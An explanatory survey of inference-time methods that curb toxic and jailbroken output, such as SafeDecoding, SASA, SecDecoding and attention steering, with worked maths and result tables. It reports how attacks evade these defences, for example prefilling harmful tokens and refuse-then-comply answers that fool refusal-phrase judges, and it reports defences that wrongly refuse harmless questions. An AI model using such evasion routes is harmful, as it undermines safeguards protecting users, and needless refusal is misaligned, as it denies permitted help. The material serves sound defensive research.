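# SafeDecoding and attention steering: suppressing toxic output without retraining the model

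## How a language model produces text, and where it can be changed

*SafeDecoding* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) changes a language model's token probabilities, the numbers used to pick each next piece of text. Attention steering is a separate family of methods that changes how the model uses earlier parts of the text when computing those probabilities.

SafeDecoding and attention steering both aim to make a model less likely to write abusive or dangerous text. They act during generation and leave the original model's weights, the numbers set by training, unchanged. Part of their appeal is that they take less work than retraining the model. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *CausalDetox* that fine-tuning on curated examples or human feedback takes extensive annotation, while filters that delete listed words miss toxicity that depends on context.

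### From text to the next token

A language model processes text in units called tokens, which can be whole words, fragments of words or punctuation marks. Its vocabulary is a fixed list of tokens. The open models from October and November 2026 in Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery* have vocabularies of roughly 115,000 to 250,000 tokens. Given the text so far, the model computes a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A function called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of all the results.

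The program then chooses one token. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token. Sampling draws one at random in proportion to the probabilities, usually after discarding unlikely candidates. Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens, and top-p sampling keeps the smallest set whose probabilities add up to at least p. The program appends the chosen token to the text and runs the model again, until the model produces an end marker or the text reaches a length limit. The choice of rule affects how experiments compare. *DETAM* (Li, Jiang and Wei, 2025), which describes a defence that edits attention, used greedy decoding so that others could reproduce its results. *Steering Language Models Before They Speak* (An, Park and colleagues, 2026) used sampling with p = 0.95, so its outputs vary from run to run.

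### One layer, in order

Nearly all current language models are based on the transformer, which Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Attention Is All You Need*. A transformer first converts each token into a vector, a list of numbers. This vector is the initial value of the residual stream, a vector at each position in the text that the model updates layer by layer. Each layer has an attention part followed by a feed-forward part, and both add their output to the stream.

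The attention part consists of several heads that work in parallel. At each position a head multiplies the residual vector by three learned matrices, which yields a query, a key and a value vector. To update the current position, the head takes the dot product of that position's query with the key of every position up to and including it. It divides each dot product by √d, where d is the length of a key, and applies softmax. The results are the attention weights, which are never negative and sum to one. The head output is the sum of the value vectors, each multiplied by its weight. With the queries, keys and values of all positions stacked into matrices Q, K and V, the whole operation is

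Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

Vaswani and colleagues added the division because they suspected that large dot products would push softmax into a region with very small gradients, which would slow training. A mask sets the scores of later positions to minus infinity, so their weights are zero and the model cannot attend to them. Another learned matrix maps each head's output to the width of the residual stream, and the layer adds the results to the stream.

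The feed-forward layer comes next. In the original transformer its formula is

FFN(x) = max(0, xW₁ + b₁)W₂ + b₂

Here x is the residual vector at one position, W₁ and W₂ are learned matrices, and b₁ and b₂ are learned offsets. The outputs of the max operation are the activations of the layer's neurons. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes each column of W₁ as detecting a pattern in the residual vector, and each row of W₂ as a fixed vector that the layer adds to the residual vector in proportion to the matching neuron's activation.

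Most large models now use a gated version called SwiGLU, which Lyu, Xu and colleagues call the default choice in *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026). *GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (2020) gives it as (Swish(xW) ⊗ xV)W₂, where Swish multiplies a number by its own sigmoid and ⊗ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. (This V is a weight matrix, unrelated to the value vectors of attention.) Each neuron still scales one fixed output vector.

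A feed-forward layer processes each position separately, whereas an attention head also draws on earlier positions. Information passes between the two only through the residual stream, as *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) states in a formal proposition. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers, puts about two-thirds of a model's parameters in the feed-forward layers. The original transformer's dimensions give the same figure. With a residual width of 512 and 2,048 neurons, the four attention matrices hold about one million numbers per layer and the two feed-forward matrices about two million.

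In a toy example of these steps, the text is "You fool", the vectors have two entries, and there is one attention head. The example omits offsets, masks, the head's output matrix and the rescaling step that comes before each part in modern models. At "fool", the query is (1, 1). The key of "You" is (1, 0) and the key of "fool" is (1, 2), so the dot products are 1 and 3. Dividing these by √2 gives 0.71 and 2.12, which softmax turns into attention weights of 0.20 and 0.80. With value vectors (1, 0) for "You" and (0, 1) for "fool", the head output is (0.20, 0.80). If the residual vector at "fool" was (1, 0), adding the head output makes it (1.20, 0.80).

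The feed-forward layer in this example has two neurons. The first adds the two entries of the residual vector and gets 2.00. The second subtracts the first entry from the second and gets −0.40, which the max operation sets to zero. The first neuron's output vector is (0, 1), so the layer adds 2.00 times that vector, and the residual vector becomes (1.20, 2.80). Suppose only two tokens can follow, a full stop whose score is the first entry and a further insult whose score is the second. Softmax gives the full stop a probability of 0.17 and the insult 0.83. Without the feed-forward layer's contribution, the full stop would have been more likely, at 0.60 to 0.40. These numbers are invented, and it would take experiments to find out whether real models behave this way.

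### Where an intervention can enter

Every quantity in the example is a place where a program could step in and write a different number.

| Place | Value in the example | Typical change |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 0.20 and 0.80 | Move weight from one earlier token to another |
| Cached keys and values | Keys (1, 0) and (1, 2); values (1, 0) and (0, 1) | Rewrite what the model stored for a token |
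| Head output | (0.20, 0.80) | Add a vector to one head's result, or rescale it |
| Feed-forward neurons | 2.00 and 0 | Strengthen, weaken or silence a neuron |
| Residual stream | (1.20, 2.80) | Add a steering vector to the whole state |
| Output probabilities | 0.17 and 0.83 | Favour or penalise candidate tokens |

*DETAM* belongs in the first row. It raises the attention weights in selected heads on the tokens that express what the user actually wants, so the text of an attack gets relatively less weight.

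A language model stores the keys and values of earlier tokens in a key-value cache so that it doesn't have to recompute them at every step. It fills the cache once for the prompt, then adds one key and value per layer and head for each token it generates. *Enhancing Instruction Following of LLMs via Activation Steering with Dynamic Rejection* (2026) distinguishes methods that add a bias to the attention scores from methods that edit the cached vectors. Its own method rescales keys. *Memory Inception* (2026) lists several recent related methods, some of which steer keys to highlight a span of the prompt, while another edits the cache of a frozen model directly.

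*CausalDetox* selects attention heads whose outputs are related to toxicity and adds a vector to each head's output. The vector points from the head's average output on toxic sentences towards its average output on non-toxic paraphrases. *SGM* (2025), a detoxification method for models that handle both images and text, works on individual neurons.

Editing the residual stream is the least precise of the internal options, because the edit mixes with everything the layers have written so far, but it can have a large effect. In *Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?*, Wang, Zou and Wu (2026) found a direction associated with flattering the user and added it to the residual stream of a two-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model. Adding it made 87.7% of initially independent answers sycophantic. Subtracting it was less effective, reversing 57.4% of initially sycophantic answers. *Test-Time Detoxification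 without Training or Learning Anything* (2026) shifts the input embeddings, at the very start of the stream, towards lower toxicity.

SafeDecoding works at the other end, in the last row, where it blends the probabilities of two models. SWAI, a simpler method by An and colleagues, also works there. Among the candidates that the model already ranks highly, it adds a constant to the scores of those most typical of the desired kind of text.

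The table assumes that every layer has attention weights and a cache to edit. This is true of the models on which Li and colleagues tested *DETAM*, such as LLaMA-2-7b-chat, but not of many recent hybrid models. Most layers in these hybrids use linear attention, which compresses earlier tokens into a fixed-size state instead of keeping an entry for each one. Qwen3.5-27B has 48 linear-attention layers and 16 softmax-attention layers, according to *Who Asks, Who Answers* (Zeng, Feng and Chen, 2026). Raschka's gallery includes a 2.8-trillion-parameter model from November 2026, derived from Kimi K3, with 69 linear-attention layers and 24 softmax-attention layers.

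The linear-attention layers also influence what the softmax layers look up. Zeng and colleagues gave Qwen3.5-9B a small dictionary and a question about one entry. They then replaced the output of one block of linear-attention layers, at the final position only, with the output recorded for a question about a different entry. The model answered the other question in 97 to 99% of cases. An intervention confined to softmax attention can therefore act on fewer layers in a hybrid model, and the queries in those layers depend on components that the intervention does not change.

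Many large models now split their feed-forward layers into "experts" and use only a few for each token (8 of 256, plus one shared, in Tencent's Hy4), so the model may not use a given neuron for most of a text.

### Toxic text and harmful compliance

"Harmful output" covers two things, and most experiments measure one or the other. Toxic text is insulting, hateful or abusive language. Harmful compliance means answering a dangerous request that the model should refuse. A polite guide to making a bomb is harmful compliance with hardly a toxic word in it, while a refusal that calls the user an idiot is toxic but withholds the dangerous answer. An and colleagues make a related distinction when they class toxicity, like politeness and reading level, as a matter of how a model writes rather than what it writes about.

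Researchers usually score toxicity with an automatic classifier, most commonly Perspective API, which returns a number between 0 and 1. According to *Characteristics of Harmful Text* (2022), Perspective defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make someone leave a discussion. The paper says Perspective was trained on online comments, including those from the New York Times and Wikipedia, and that its scores may mean little for generated text that differs greatly from those comments in length, topic or style.

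The usual measure of harmful compliance is the attack success rate, the share of jailbreaks that succeed. A jailbreak is a prompt written to get an answer that the model would normally refuse. Li and colleagues judged success in two ways, by searching for stock refusal phrases and by having an AI agent evaluate the response. Averaged over five attacks on an undefended LLaMA-2-7b-chat, the success rate was 46.0% by the phrase search and 31.8% by the agent. The choice of judge alone changed the rate by 14 points, which is a reason not to compare rates across papers too closely.

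Some papers measure toxicity and harmful responses separately. *Instruction Following by Principled Boosting Attention of Large Language Models* (2025) runs its toxicity test on 100 texts with Perspective scores above 0.5, and counts a success when steering brings the score below 0.5. Its jailbreak test uses separate collections of harmful requests. *SGM* reports both a rate of harmful responses and a Perspective score.

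Progress on one measure may not carry over to the other. In a second experiment, Wang, Zou and Wu added the flattery direction while fine-tuning on sycophantic answers, then removed it afterwards. This left their largest model 62.0% less sycophantic than ordinary fine-tuning did, but its refusal of directly stated harmful requests rose by only 2.1%. The experiment concerned sycophancy rather than toxicity, and it involved training the model, but it shows that a model's manner can change much more than what it will help with.

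### What "without retraining" can mean

In the strictest sense, "without retraining" means training nothing at all. SWAI comes close to this because it needs no auxiliary model and its scores are word statistics, computed once from labelled collections of text.

"Without retraining" is also used more loosely to include methods that train small added parts while leaving the model's original weights unchanged. Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026) describe the main kinds in *From Weights to Activations*. Adapters are small modules inserted between layers, prefix tuning learns vectors placed before the input, and low-rank adaptation (LoRA) learns a compact correction to the weight matrices. All of them still require gradient-based training, though sometimes very little. *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (2026) reports a method that trained 0.04% as many parameters as full fine-tuning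 and came within 0.2 to 0.9% of its accuracy.

SafeDecoding uses both the original model and a fine-tuned copy during generation. Xu and colleagues fine-tune the copy with LoRA so that it refuses more firmly. The original keeps its weights, but someone has to train the copy and run it alongside the original.

A reader can't tell from the papers' labels which case applies. Li and colleagues call *DETAM* "finetuning-free", and in their experiments they prompt a model to find the user's intention, but they also offer the option of training a small language model to do this. The steering version of *CausalDetox* leaves the main model frozen but fits a small neural network and a linear model to decide which heads to steer. Another version fine-tunes the projection weights of the chosen heads, which is clearly retraining.

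## SafeDecoding: blending the token probabilities of two models

Even when a jailbreak succeeds, the first words of a refusal often remain among the model's likely next tokens. Xu and colleagues saw this when Vicuna-7B, an open chat model from 2023, began its response to a jailbreak prompt. "Sure" was by far the most probable first token, but "I", "Sorry" and "As", which often begin a refusal, were still among the most probable. SafeDecoding makes those openings more probable and "Sure" less probable. It decides which tokens to favour by comparing the model with a fine-tuned copy, called the expert.

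### Training the expert

Xu and colleagues built a small training set from 36 harmful queries in 18 categories, including fraud, weapons and harassment. They had the original model answer each query twice and kept only the answers that GPT-4 classed as explicit refusals, which left at most 72 pairs of query and response. Fine-tuning a copy on these pairs with LoRA took less than a minute per model.

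The researchers fine-tuned the expert on the model's own refusals because fine-tuning on a public dataset tends to change a model's choice of words, especially at the start of a response. The original model and the expert would then share fewer top candidates, and since SafeDecoding picks only from shared candidates, it could choose a token that makes no sense in context. Dolphin, an uncensored variant of Llama 2, rarely refused anything, so the researchers wrote a system prompt that told it to reject every request.

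### Choosing the opening tokens

At each of the first m steps of a response, both models process the same text and SafeDecoding ranks the tokens by each model's probabilities. It takes the top k tokens from each ranking and keeps those that appear in both, using the smallest k that leaves at least c tokens. Each remaining token x then gets the score

P(x) = p(x) + α(p′(x) − p(x))

where p is the original model's probability, p′ is the expert's, and α sets the strength of the correction. Xu and colleagues used m = 2, c = 5 and α = 3. From the third token on, the original model continues alone.

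Suppose the original gives "Sure" a probability of 0.80 and "I" 0.05, while the expert gives them 0.10 and 0.85. "Sure" scores 0.80 + 3 × (0.10 − 0.80) = −1.30 and "I" scores 0.05 + 3 × (0.85 − 0.05) = 2.45, so the response begins with "I".

A score of −1.30 can't be a probability. Xu and colleagues write only that they normalise the scores to sum to one, without explaining how they handle negative scores. Wang, Zhu and Cheng (2025), who later re-tested the method in *Speculative Safety-Aware Decoding*, give softmax as an example of this step. The choice of normalisation hardly matters under greedy decoding, which Xu and colleagues used in their main tests, because the highest-scoring token is chosen either way. But it matters for sampling. If the other three candidates had scores near zero, softmax would give "I" a probability of only about 0.78. Xu and colleagues found that attacks succeeded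 somewhat more often under top-p sampling as p increased.

"Blending" is a loose word for this formula. With α = 3 it equals 3p′ − 2p, which puts each token's score beyond the expert's probability instead of between the two models' probabilities. SafeDecoding can therefore refuse a request that both models would have answered. If the expert in the example gave "Sure" 0.70 and "I" 0.25, it would answer when run alone. But the formula would score "Sure" at 0.50 and "I" at 0.65, so the response would still open like a refusal.

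### Results on models from 2023

Xu and colleagues measured attack success rates on six collections of jailbreak prompts by searching the responses for refusal phrases. The table gives the rates without and with SafeDecoding for three of the five models they tested.

| Test set | Vicuna-7B | Llama-2-7b-chat | Dolphin-llama2-7b |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 100% → 4% | 32% → 0% | 96% → 24% |
| AutoDAN | 88% → 0% | 2% → 0% | 98% → 40% |
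| PAIR | 88% → 4% | 18% → 4% | 82% → 64% |
| DeepInception | 100% → 0% | 10% → 0% | 100% → 100% |
| SAP30 | 83% → 9% | 0% → 0% | 89% → 65% |
| Template | 40% → 5% | 0% → 0% | 89% → 44% |

The improvement on Vicuna was very large. Llama 2 already resisted most of these prompts. Dolphin remained easy to jailbreak, and it still complied with 66% of the harmful questions in one collection when they were asked without a jailbreak, down from 90%. This is roughly what we would expect if SafeDecoding depends on refusals that the original model already ranks fairly high.

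The expert model did worse alone than when combined with the original model. On Vicuna, it let through 18% of the PAIR prompts and also refused many harmless requests. It scored 3.46 on MT-Bench, which rates answers to ordinary instructions from 1 to 10, while the original model scored 6.70 and SafeDecoding scored 6.63. On Llama 2, SafeDecoding lowered the score from 6.38 to 6.07. Generation with SafeDecoding took 7% longer per token on Vicuna and 3% longer on Llama 2.

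However, in 31 of 250 responses (12%), the model refused and then complied. That is a sizable share, though Xu and colleagues call such cases rare, and a search for refusal phrases counts them as safe. Similar responses may explain an odd result for Guanaco, another of the five models. Its attack success rate on DeepInception fell from 100% to 2%, but GPT-4 still gave the responses an average harm score of 2.54 on a scale from 1 (harmless) to 5.

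### The limits of correcting two tokens

SafeDecoding adjusts the final token probabilities, so it can be used without knowing where in the network harmful text originates. Attention heads and feed-forward layers all affect the next token through these probabilities, and the method corrects their combined result. In the "You fool" example, it could have lowered the probability of the insult without anyone knowing that the feed-forward layer was responsible.

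SafeDecoding blends the two models' probabilities only for the first two tokens of a response. Xu and colleagues chose this limit partly because earlier research had found that an affirmative opening is enough to trigger a harmful answer. They also expected that intervening at every step would make responses slow and overcautious.

Later experiments partly support this reasoning. They show that a response's opening words strongly affect whether a jailbreak succeeds, but that a refusal-like opening doesn't guarantee a refusal. In *SecDecoding*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) forced models to begin their responses to 100 jailbreak prompts with particular words. Starting with "I" reduced the attack success rate on Vicuna only from 85% to 70%, while "I'm" reduced it to 38%. On Qwen2-7B, "I'm" reduced it from 85% to 19%.

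Wang, Zhu and Cheng tested SafeDecoding on 330 harmful instructions, starting the model's response with the first 10, 20 or 40 tokens of a harmful answer. SafeDecoding made almost no difference. With 20 tokens in place, the attack success rate on Llama-2-7b-chat was 34.2% without the defence and 34.5% with it, and on Vicuna it was 68.8% in both cases. On more ordinary jailbreaks they largely reproduced the original findings, with Vicuna's rate falling from 86% to 0% on GCG and from 80% to 4% on PAIR.

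Their measurements of side effects are less favourable than the original ones. On XSTest, a collection of harmless questions that look dangerous, Llama-2-7b-chat wrongly refused 20.0% of the questions on its own and 28.4% with SafeDecoding, as judged by another model. When refusals were counted by searching for refusal phrases, the rate rose from 26.8% to 65.6%. Vicuna's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, dropped from 24.6% to 15.5%, although Llama 2 lost only about a point.

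All of these experiments concern harmful compliance. Toxic text is a harder target for a method that stops after two tokens, since an insult can come at any point in a sentence. There is also evidence that useful warning signs appear later in a response. *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks via In-Decoding Safety-Awareness Probing* (2026) reads a safety signal from the model during generation, which separated harmful from harmless responses much better than probing the finished text did. *Gradient-Controlled Decoding*, by contrast, concentrates even more on the opening. It uses gradients to flag an unsafe prompt, then fixes one or two refusal tokens in advance instead of making them more probable.

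### Smaller experts

Another drawback is the expert's size. *Light Alignment Improves LLM Safety via Model Self-Reflection with a Single Neuron* (2026) points out that LoRA produces an expert of the same scale as the base model. *TrajGuard* (2026) objects more generally to the data, computation and deployment work that auxiliary safety models require.

SafeInfer, one of SafeDecoding's successors, uses examples of safe answers to shift the model's hidden states, then adjusts the token probabilities. According to Wang, Zhu and Cheng, it still relies on a fine-tuned model of similar size, as SafeDecoding does. *Tutoring Large Language Models to be Domain-adaptive, Precise and Safe* (2026) compares the two methods and also tests SafeInfer's first step alone, so the effect of shifting the hidden states can be separated from that of adjusting the probabilities.

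SSD replaces SafeDecoding's expert model with a model of 1.1 billion parameters. The small model drafts three tokens at a time and the large one checks them in parallel, an established way to speed up generation. SSD also tracks how often the two models agree. When they agree often, it chooses mainly from the candidates they share, as SafeDecoding does. When they rarely agree, which suggests a harmful request, it chooses from all the top candidates of either model, so a refusal stays available even if the large model ranks it low.

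This works much better once a harmful answer has begun. With 20 harmful tokens in place, SSD reduced the attack success rate to 5.8% on Llama-2-7b-chat and 10.3% on Vicuna. It also generated text faster than the undefended models. However, on Vicuna it let through 18% of PAIR prompts and 10% of GCG prompts, compared with 4% and 0% for SafeDecoding. The GSM8K score of Llama-2-13b-chat also fell from 32.3% to 26.5%, perhaps because a small expert is too weak at mathematics to help choose the tokens of a solution.

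SecDecoding handles that problem by using two small models, a base version and a copy fine-tuned to refuse. It adds only the difference between their logits to those of the large model:

z̃ = z + αₜ(z_expert − z_base)

If both small models are equally bad at mathematics, their errors should largely cancel. The strength of the correction also varies, following αₜ = 10(1 − e^(−10d))e^(−0.05(t − 1)), where t is the position of the token and d measures how much the small models disagree about a list of words typical of refusing or agreeing. On a harmless request, d is close to zero and so is the correction. Where the disagreement persists, the strength halves about every 14 tokens, so SecDecoding can keep correcting the text long after SafeDecoding would have stopped.

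Wang, Liu and colleagues compared the two methods on newer and larger models, averaging over seven collections of jailbreak prompts.

| Target model | No defence | SafeDecoding | SecDecoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 68% | 13% | 1% |
| Qwen2-72B, uncensored | 88% | 79% | 8% |
| Llama 3 8B, uncensored | 63% | 3% | 3% |
| Llama 3 70B, uncensored | 90% | 71% | 12% |

SafeDecoding did badly on the two largest models, but the comparison may be unfair. The researchers say they lacked the computing resources to tune it extensively, and the result for the 8B model suggests this mattered. On that model, SafeDecoding reduced the attack success rate to 3%, but the helpfulness rating also fell, from 4.37 to 2.29 out of 5, possibly because the expert had learned to refuse almost anything. SecDecoding's helpfulness rating on the same model was 4.07. The same training recipe may have been too strong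 for one model and too weak for others.

SecDecoding's figures also need some caution. The researchers looked for refusal phrases in responses of at most 32 tokens, so they would have missed a model that refused at first and complied later. On another collection, DAN, the method still let through 28% to 44% of prompts, depending on the model. The researchers also report near-perfect results on GPT-3.5, but the attack success rates listed for it without the defense are identical to those for Qwen2-7B on all five test sets. This looks like a copying error, so the GPT-3.5 results are best left aside.

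### Doing without a second model

Ko, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Can Become Strong Self-Detoxifiers*, use no expert model. Their method, SASA, targets toxic text and acts at every token. They assume that the model's final internal vector, or embedding, already contains enough information to distinguish toxic from non-toxic text.

To find the boundary, they ran about two million human-rated online comments through the model and recorded the embedding at the last token of each. They then calculated the average embedding of the non-toxic comments, μ₁, the average of the toxic ones, μ₂, and a shared covariance matrix Σ, which describes how embeddings vary around those averages. The boundary follows directly, without gradient-based training. The signed distance of a text with embedding g from the boundary is

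margin = wᵀ(g − b) / ‖w‖, where w = Σ⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₂)/2 and b = (μ₁ + μ₂)/2

A positive margin means the text is on the non-toxic side of the boundary. During generation, SASA computes the margin the text would have after each candidate token. It applies softmax to these margins, multiplies the results by a constant β and adds them to the logits. Ko and colleagues prove that this optimally balances a high expected value of the softmaxed margin against a small departure from the model's original probabilities, with β setting the balance. The guarantee covers one token at a time, and its value depends on how well the boundary separates toxic from non-toxic text.

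In one example, the prompt is an angry message that ends "I wish you". SASA cut the probability of "die" as the next word from 0.03 to 0.003.

The main test used prompts chosen because they reliably provoke toxic continuations. For each prompt, the model generated 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens, and the researchers recorded the highest Perspective score among them. On Llama-2-7b, the average of this maximum fell from 0.87 to 0.43, and the share of prompts with at least one toxic continuation fell from 97% to 45%. Perplexity, a measure of how improbable the text is under a larger model, rose from 5.3 to 7.2, so the text became somewhat less natural. RAD, an earlier method that uses a separately trained reward model, reached an average maximum of 0.48 at about the same perplexity.

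SASA worked better on Llama-3.1-8b-Instruct, a model already trained to follow instructions and behave safely. The model's average maximum toxicity fell from 0.73 to 0.23. Ko and colleagues suggest that such a model's embeddings carry more information about toxicity. SASA required moderately more time and memory. On Llama-2-7b, the full run took 3.1 hours instead of 2.9, compared with 5.6 for RAD, and used 17.3 GB of memory instead of 15.5.

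Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DSCD*, also use only the original model, but they compare its layers with one another. Applying the model's output step to an intermediate layer gives the next-token probabilities that the model would produce if it stopped there. DSCD uses three such layers along with the final one:

- The toxic layer is the one where the model's internal states differ most between a safe and an unsafe response.
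- The safety layer is the one whose next-token probabilities differ most from those of the toxic layer.
- The hallucination layer is the one whose probabilities differ most from the final output.

DSCD adds the probabilities of the hallucination and toxic layers and subtracts those of the safety layer. The result is meant to be high for tokens the model should avoid. Each plausible token's score is the logarithm of its final probability divided by this result. The result can be negative for some tokens, so the formula needs a further rule, much as SafeDecoding's does. A faster version fixes the toxic layer in advance for each model.

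On Llama-2-7b-chat, the faster version of DSCD protected less well than SafeDecoding against PAIR prompts. It reduced attack success from 18% to 10%, while SafeDecoding reduced it to 4%. But DSCD interfered less with harmless instructions. On AlpacaEval, a general collection of such instructions, the original model answered about 94% without refusing, compared with 92% with DSCD and 78% with SafeDecoding. On SafeEdit, a collection of adversarial prompts, average defence success was 57.5% without any defence, 59.6% with SafeDecoding and 62.1% with DSCD. Combining the two methods gave 62.0%, no improvement over DSCD alone.

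DSCD doesn't require training an expert, but unlike SafeDecoding, it depends on a theory of where toxicity arises. Dong and colleagues found the toxic layer near the end of the network in all three models they examined, usually layer 28 of 32 in Llama-2-7b-chat, 31 of 32 in Mistral-7B and 27 of 28 in Qwen2-7B. Knowing which layer is toxic isn't enough to determine whether its attention part or its feed-forward part is responsible for the toxicity.

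## What the equations say an attention change can reach

An attention change can weaken the feed-forward layers' contribution to toxic text without modifying those layers, because it alters the residual stream, which is their input. How much toxicity remains depends on where it came from and on what the method changes inside an attention head.

### The residual stream as a sum

*From Concepts to Components* (2025) writes the update of the residual stream at one position as

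rₗ = rₗ₋₁ + Σₕ aₗ,ₕ + mₗ

where rₗ is the stream after layer l, aₗ,ₕ is what head h adds in that layer, and mₗ is what the feed-forward layer adds. Applying this from the first layer to the last gives

final state = embedding + all head contributions + all feed-forward contributions

The model multiplies the final state by a matrix to get the logits. Ferrando and colleagues explain that this lets us measure how much each component adds directly to a token's score. But a component also has indirect effects, which *When Parts Are Greater Than Sums* (2024) defines as its influence on the output through components in later layers. These effects aren't visible in the sum of direct contributions, because each term depends on earlier terms.

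A head's contribution has parts of its own. The Transformer Circuits Thread, a series of articles on the inner workings of transformers, separates the choice of tokens to move information from, which the attention weights make, from the content that moves, which depends on the value and output matrices. With room for the edits that researchers make, one head's contribution is

a = W(s · Σⱼ αⱼvⱼ + θ)

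Here αⱼ is the attention weight on token j, vⱼ is its value vector and W is the head's output matrix. In an unedited model the scale s is 1 and the added vector θ is zero. Methods that steer attention change the weights α, the stored keys and values, the scale s or the vector θ.

### A worked example

Suppose a larger value along a "toxic" direction in the residual stream makes toxic words more likely. The current token contributes 0.6 to this direction and an attention head adds 1.0. A feed-forward neuron then adds max(0, 3(x − 0.4)), where x is the sum so far. Since x is 1.6, the neuron adds 3.6 and the total is 5.2.

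Without the head's contribution, x is 0.6. This is still above the neuron's threshold of 0.4, so the neuron adds 0.6 and the total is 1.2. The total has fallen by 4.0, although the head added only 1.0. That 1.0 is the direct effect, the drop we would see if we held the neuron's output at 3.6. The other 3.0 is the indirect effect, which occurs because the neuron receives a smaller input.

The remaining 1.2 comes entirely from the current token, half directly and half through the neuron. If the token had contributed 0.3 instead of 0.6, removing the head's contribution would have switched the neuron off and left only 0.3. So an attention change works best when the feed-forward layer can't activate without the signal from earlier tokens.

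The example also shows why attention's share of toxicity is hard to determine. The head directly supplies 1.0 of the 5.2, or 19%, but removing it lowers the total by 77%. Removing only the neuron lowers the total by 69%. The two reductions add up to more than 100% because each includes the 3.0 that the head and the neuron produce together. This overlap alone can make measured shares for attention and feed-forward layers differ.

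The effect also depends on the order of the parts within a layer. *Depth-Wise Inference Dynamics in Transformers* (2026) describes models, such as Pythia, in which the attention and feed-forward parts of a layer take the same state as input. The neuron in the example would then receive only the token's 0.6, and the total would be 2.2. Removing the head's contribution would lower the total by only 1.0, and any indirect effect would have to come from later layers.

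To compare the four kinds of change, suppose the head attends to two earlier tokens, an insult whose value vector contributes 1.2 to the toxic direction and a neutral word whose value vector contributes 0.2. With attention weights of 0.8 on the insult and 0.2 on the neutral word, the head adds 0.96 + 0.04 = 1.0, as before. The table shows how close to zero each change can bring this total.

| Change | Token | Head | Neuron | Total |
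|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6 | 1.0 | 3.6 | 5.2 |
| Move all attention weight to the neutral word | 0.6 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 2.0 |
| Rewrite the insult's cached value from 1.2 to −0.8 | 0.6 | −0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| Scale the head output to zero | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| Add a vector that contributes −1.6 | 0.6 | −0.6 | 0 | 0 |

### Changing the attention weights

New attention weights must still be non-negative and sum to one, so the head output is still a weighted average of the same value vectors. *Normalized Attention Without Probability Cage* (2020) notes that the output therefore stays within the convex hull of the value vectors, the smallest convex shape that contains them all. *Into the Rabbit Hull* (2025) adds that, under a mild condition, a head can reach every point of the hull.

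Changing attention can lower a head's output along the toxic direction only to the level of the least toxic value vector available to it. The lowest possible total across several heads is the sum of their individual minimums. If the conversation contains only abuse, there may be no good position to move the attention weight to.

This limit applies to one head's output. *Settling* (2026) warns against extending it to whole transformers, because later nonlinear layers can turn an average of the alternatives into something that isn't one. In the example, moving the weights lowers the head's contribution by 0.8 and the neuron's by 2.4.

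These methods assume that harmful output depends on which tokens the model attends to. *DETAM* relies on this assumption, which is plausible for many jailbreaks, where the harmful request and the text disguising it are different parts of the prompt. It is less plausible when the current token alone can trigger an insult.

### Changing cached keys and values

Changing a key affects only the attention weights in the layer where the program edits it, so the limits of reweighting still apply there. Changing a value replaces one of the vectors in the average, and the replacement can be any vector, which is how the cache edit in the table makes the head's contribution negative. A smaller attention weight requires a larger edit to get the same result. If the head gave the insult a weight of only 0.1, the insult's value would have to be −7.8 to produce the same −0.6.

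A program can also add new entries to the cache and leave the old ones alone, as prefix-tuning does with its learned vectors. With such entries in place, the head output becomes

new output = (1 − λ) × old output + λ × average of the added values

where λ is the share of attention that the added entries receive, and the average weights each added value by its attention. Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2023), in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?*, showed that a prefix therefore can't change the relative attention among the original tokens. All their weights shrink by the same factor. If a head gave the insult four times as much weight as the neutral word, it still does. To bring the example's total to zero, an added entry that contributes −1.0 would have to take 80% of the head's attention.

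An experiment demonstrated the limit on a small transformer that had learned to sort numbers in ascending order. Full fine-tuning could teach it to sort in descending order, which requires attending to the larger numbers first, but after prefix-tuning the model still attended to the zeros and could not do the new task.

Real networks have more freedom than this one-head model. *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) notes that the fixed ratios hold only within a layer. A prefix in a lower layer changes the queries, keys and values that higher layers compute, so attention among the original tokens can change there. The paper also proves that a prefix has no neutral setting on a standard head unless the head's value and output matrices multiply to zero. The added entries always take some attention, so they can also affect harmless text.

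Rewriting or outweighing stored values makes sense if harm depends on the information that earlier tokens carry. The model can then still attend to an insult, for example to respond to it, while receiving different information from it.

### Scaling a head

Multiplying a head output by a positive number changes its length but not its direction. Because the output matrix is linear, the head's contribution to the residual stream also changes only in length. *AttentionSwitch* (Obidov, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses one positive factor for the whole head at each token position. It contrasts this with ASGuard, an earlier defence that gives each dimension of the head output its own factor and so can also change the direction.

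If the example has only one attention head, scaling it can't bring the total below 1.2, because scaling can remove the head's contribution but not reverse it. Scaling several heads separately can do more. Suppose the 1.0 from attention is the sum of 1.5 from one head and −0.5 from another. Silencing only the first head leaves x at 0.1, below the neuron's threshold, so the total is also 0.1. This works because the second head was already counteracting the toxic signal.

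Attention steering assumes that a few heads matter much more than the rest and that a program can find them. If hundreds of heads each carried a little of the signal, along with much else the model needs, turning them all down would probably damage ordinary text.

Scaling a head at one position also affects later positions. Obidov and colleagues scale heads only while the model processes the prompt. This changes the residual stream at the prompt's tokens, from which later layers compute the keys and values that the model caches and uses when it generates the response. The indirect effect therefore passes through later attention heads as well as feed-forward layers.

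### Adding a vector

An added vector θ contributes Wθ to the residual stream whatever the head attends to. θ isn't confined to the convex hull of the value vectors, and in principle it can cancel what the embedding, other heads or feed-forward layers have contributed. The vector in the table offsets both the head's 1.0 and the token's 0.6 and leaves the neuron below its threshold.

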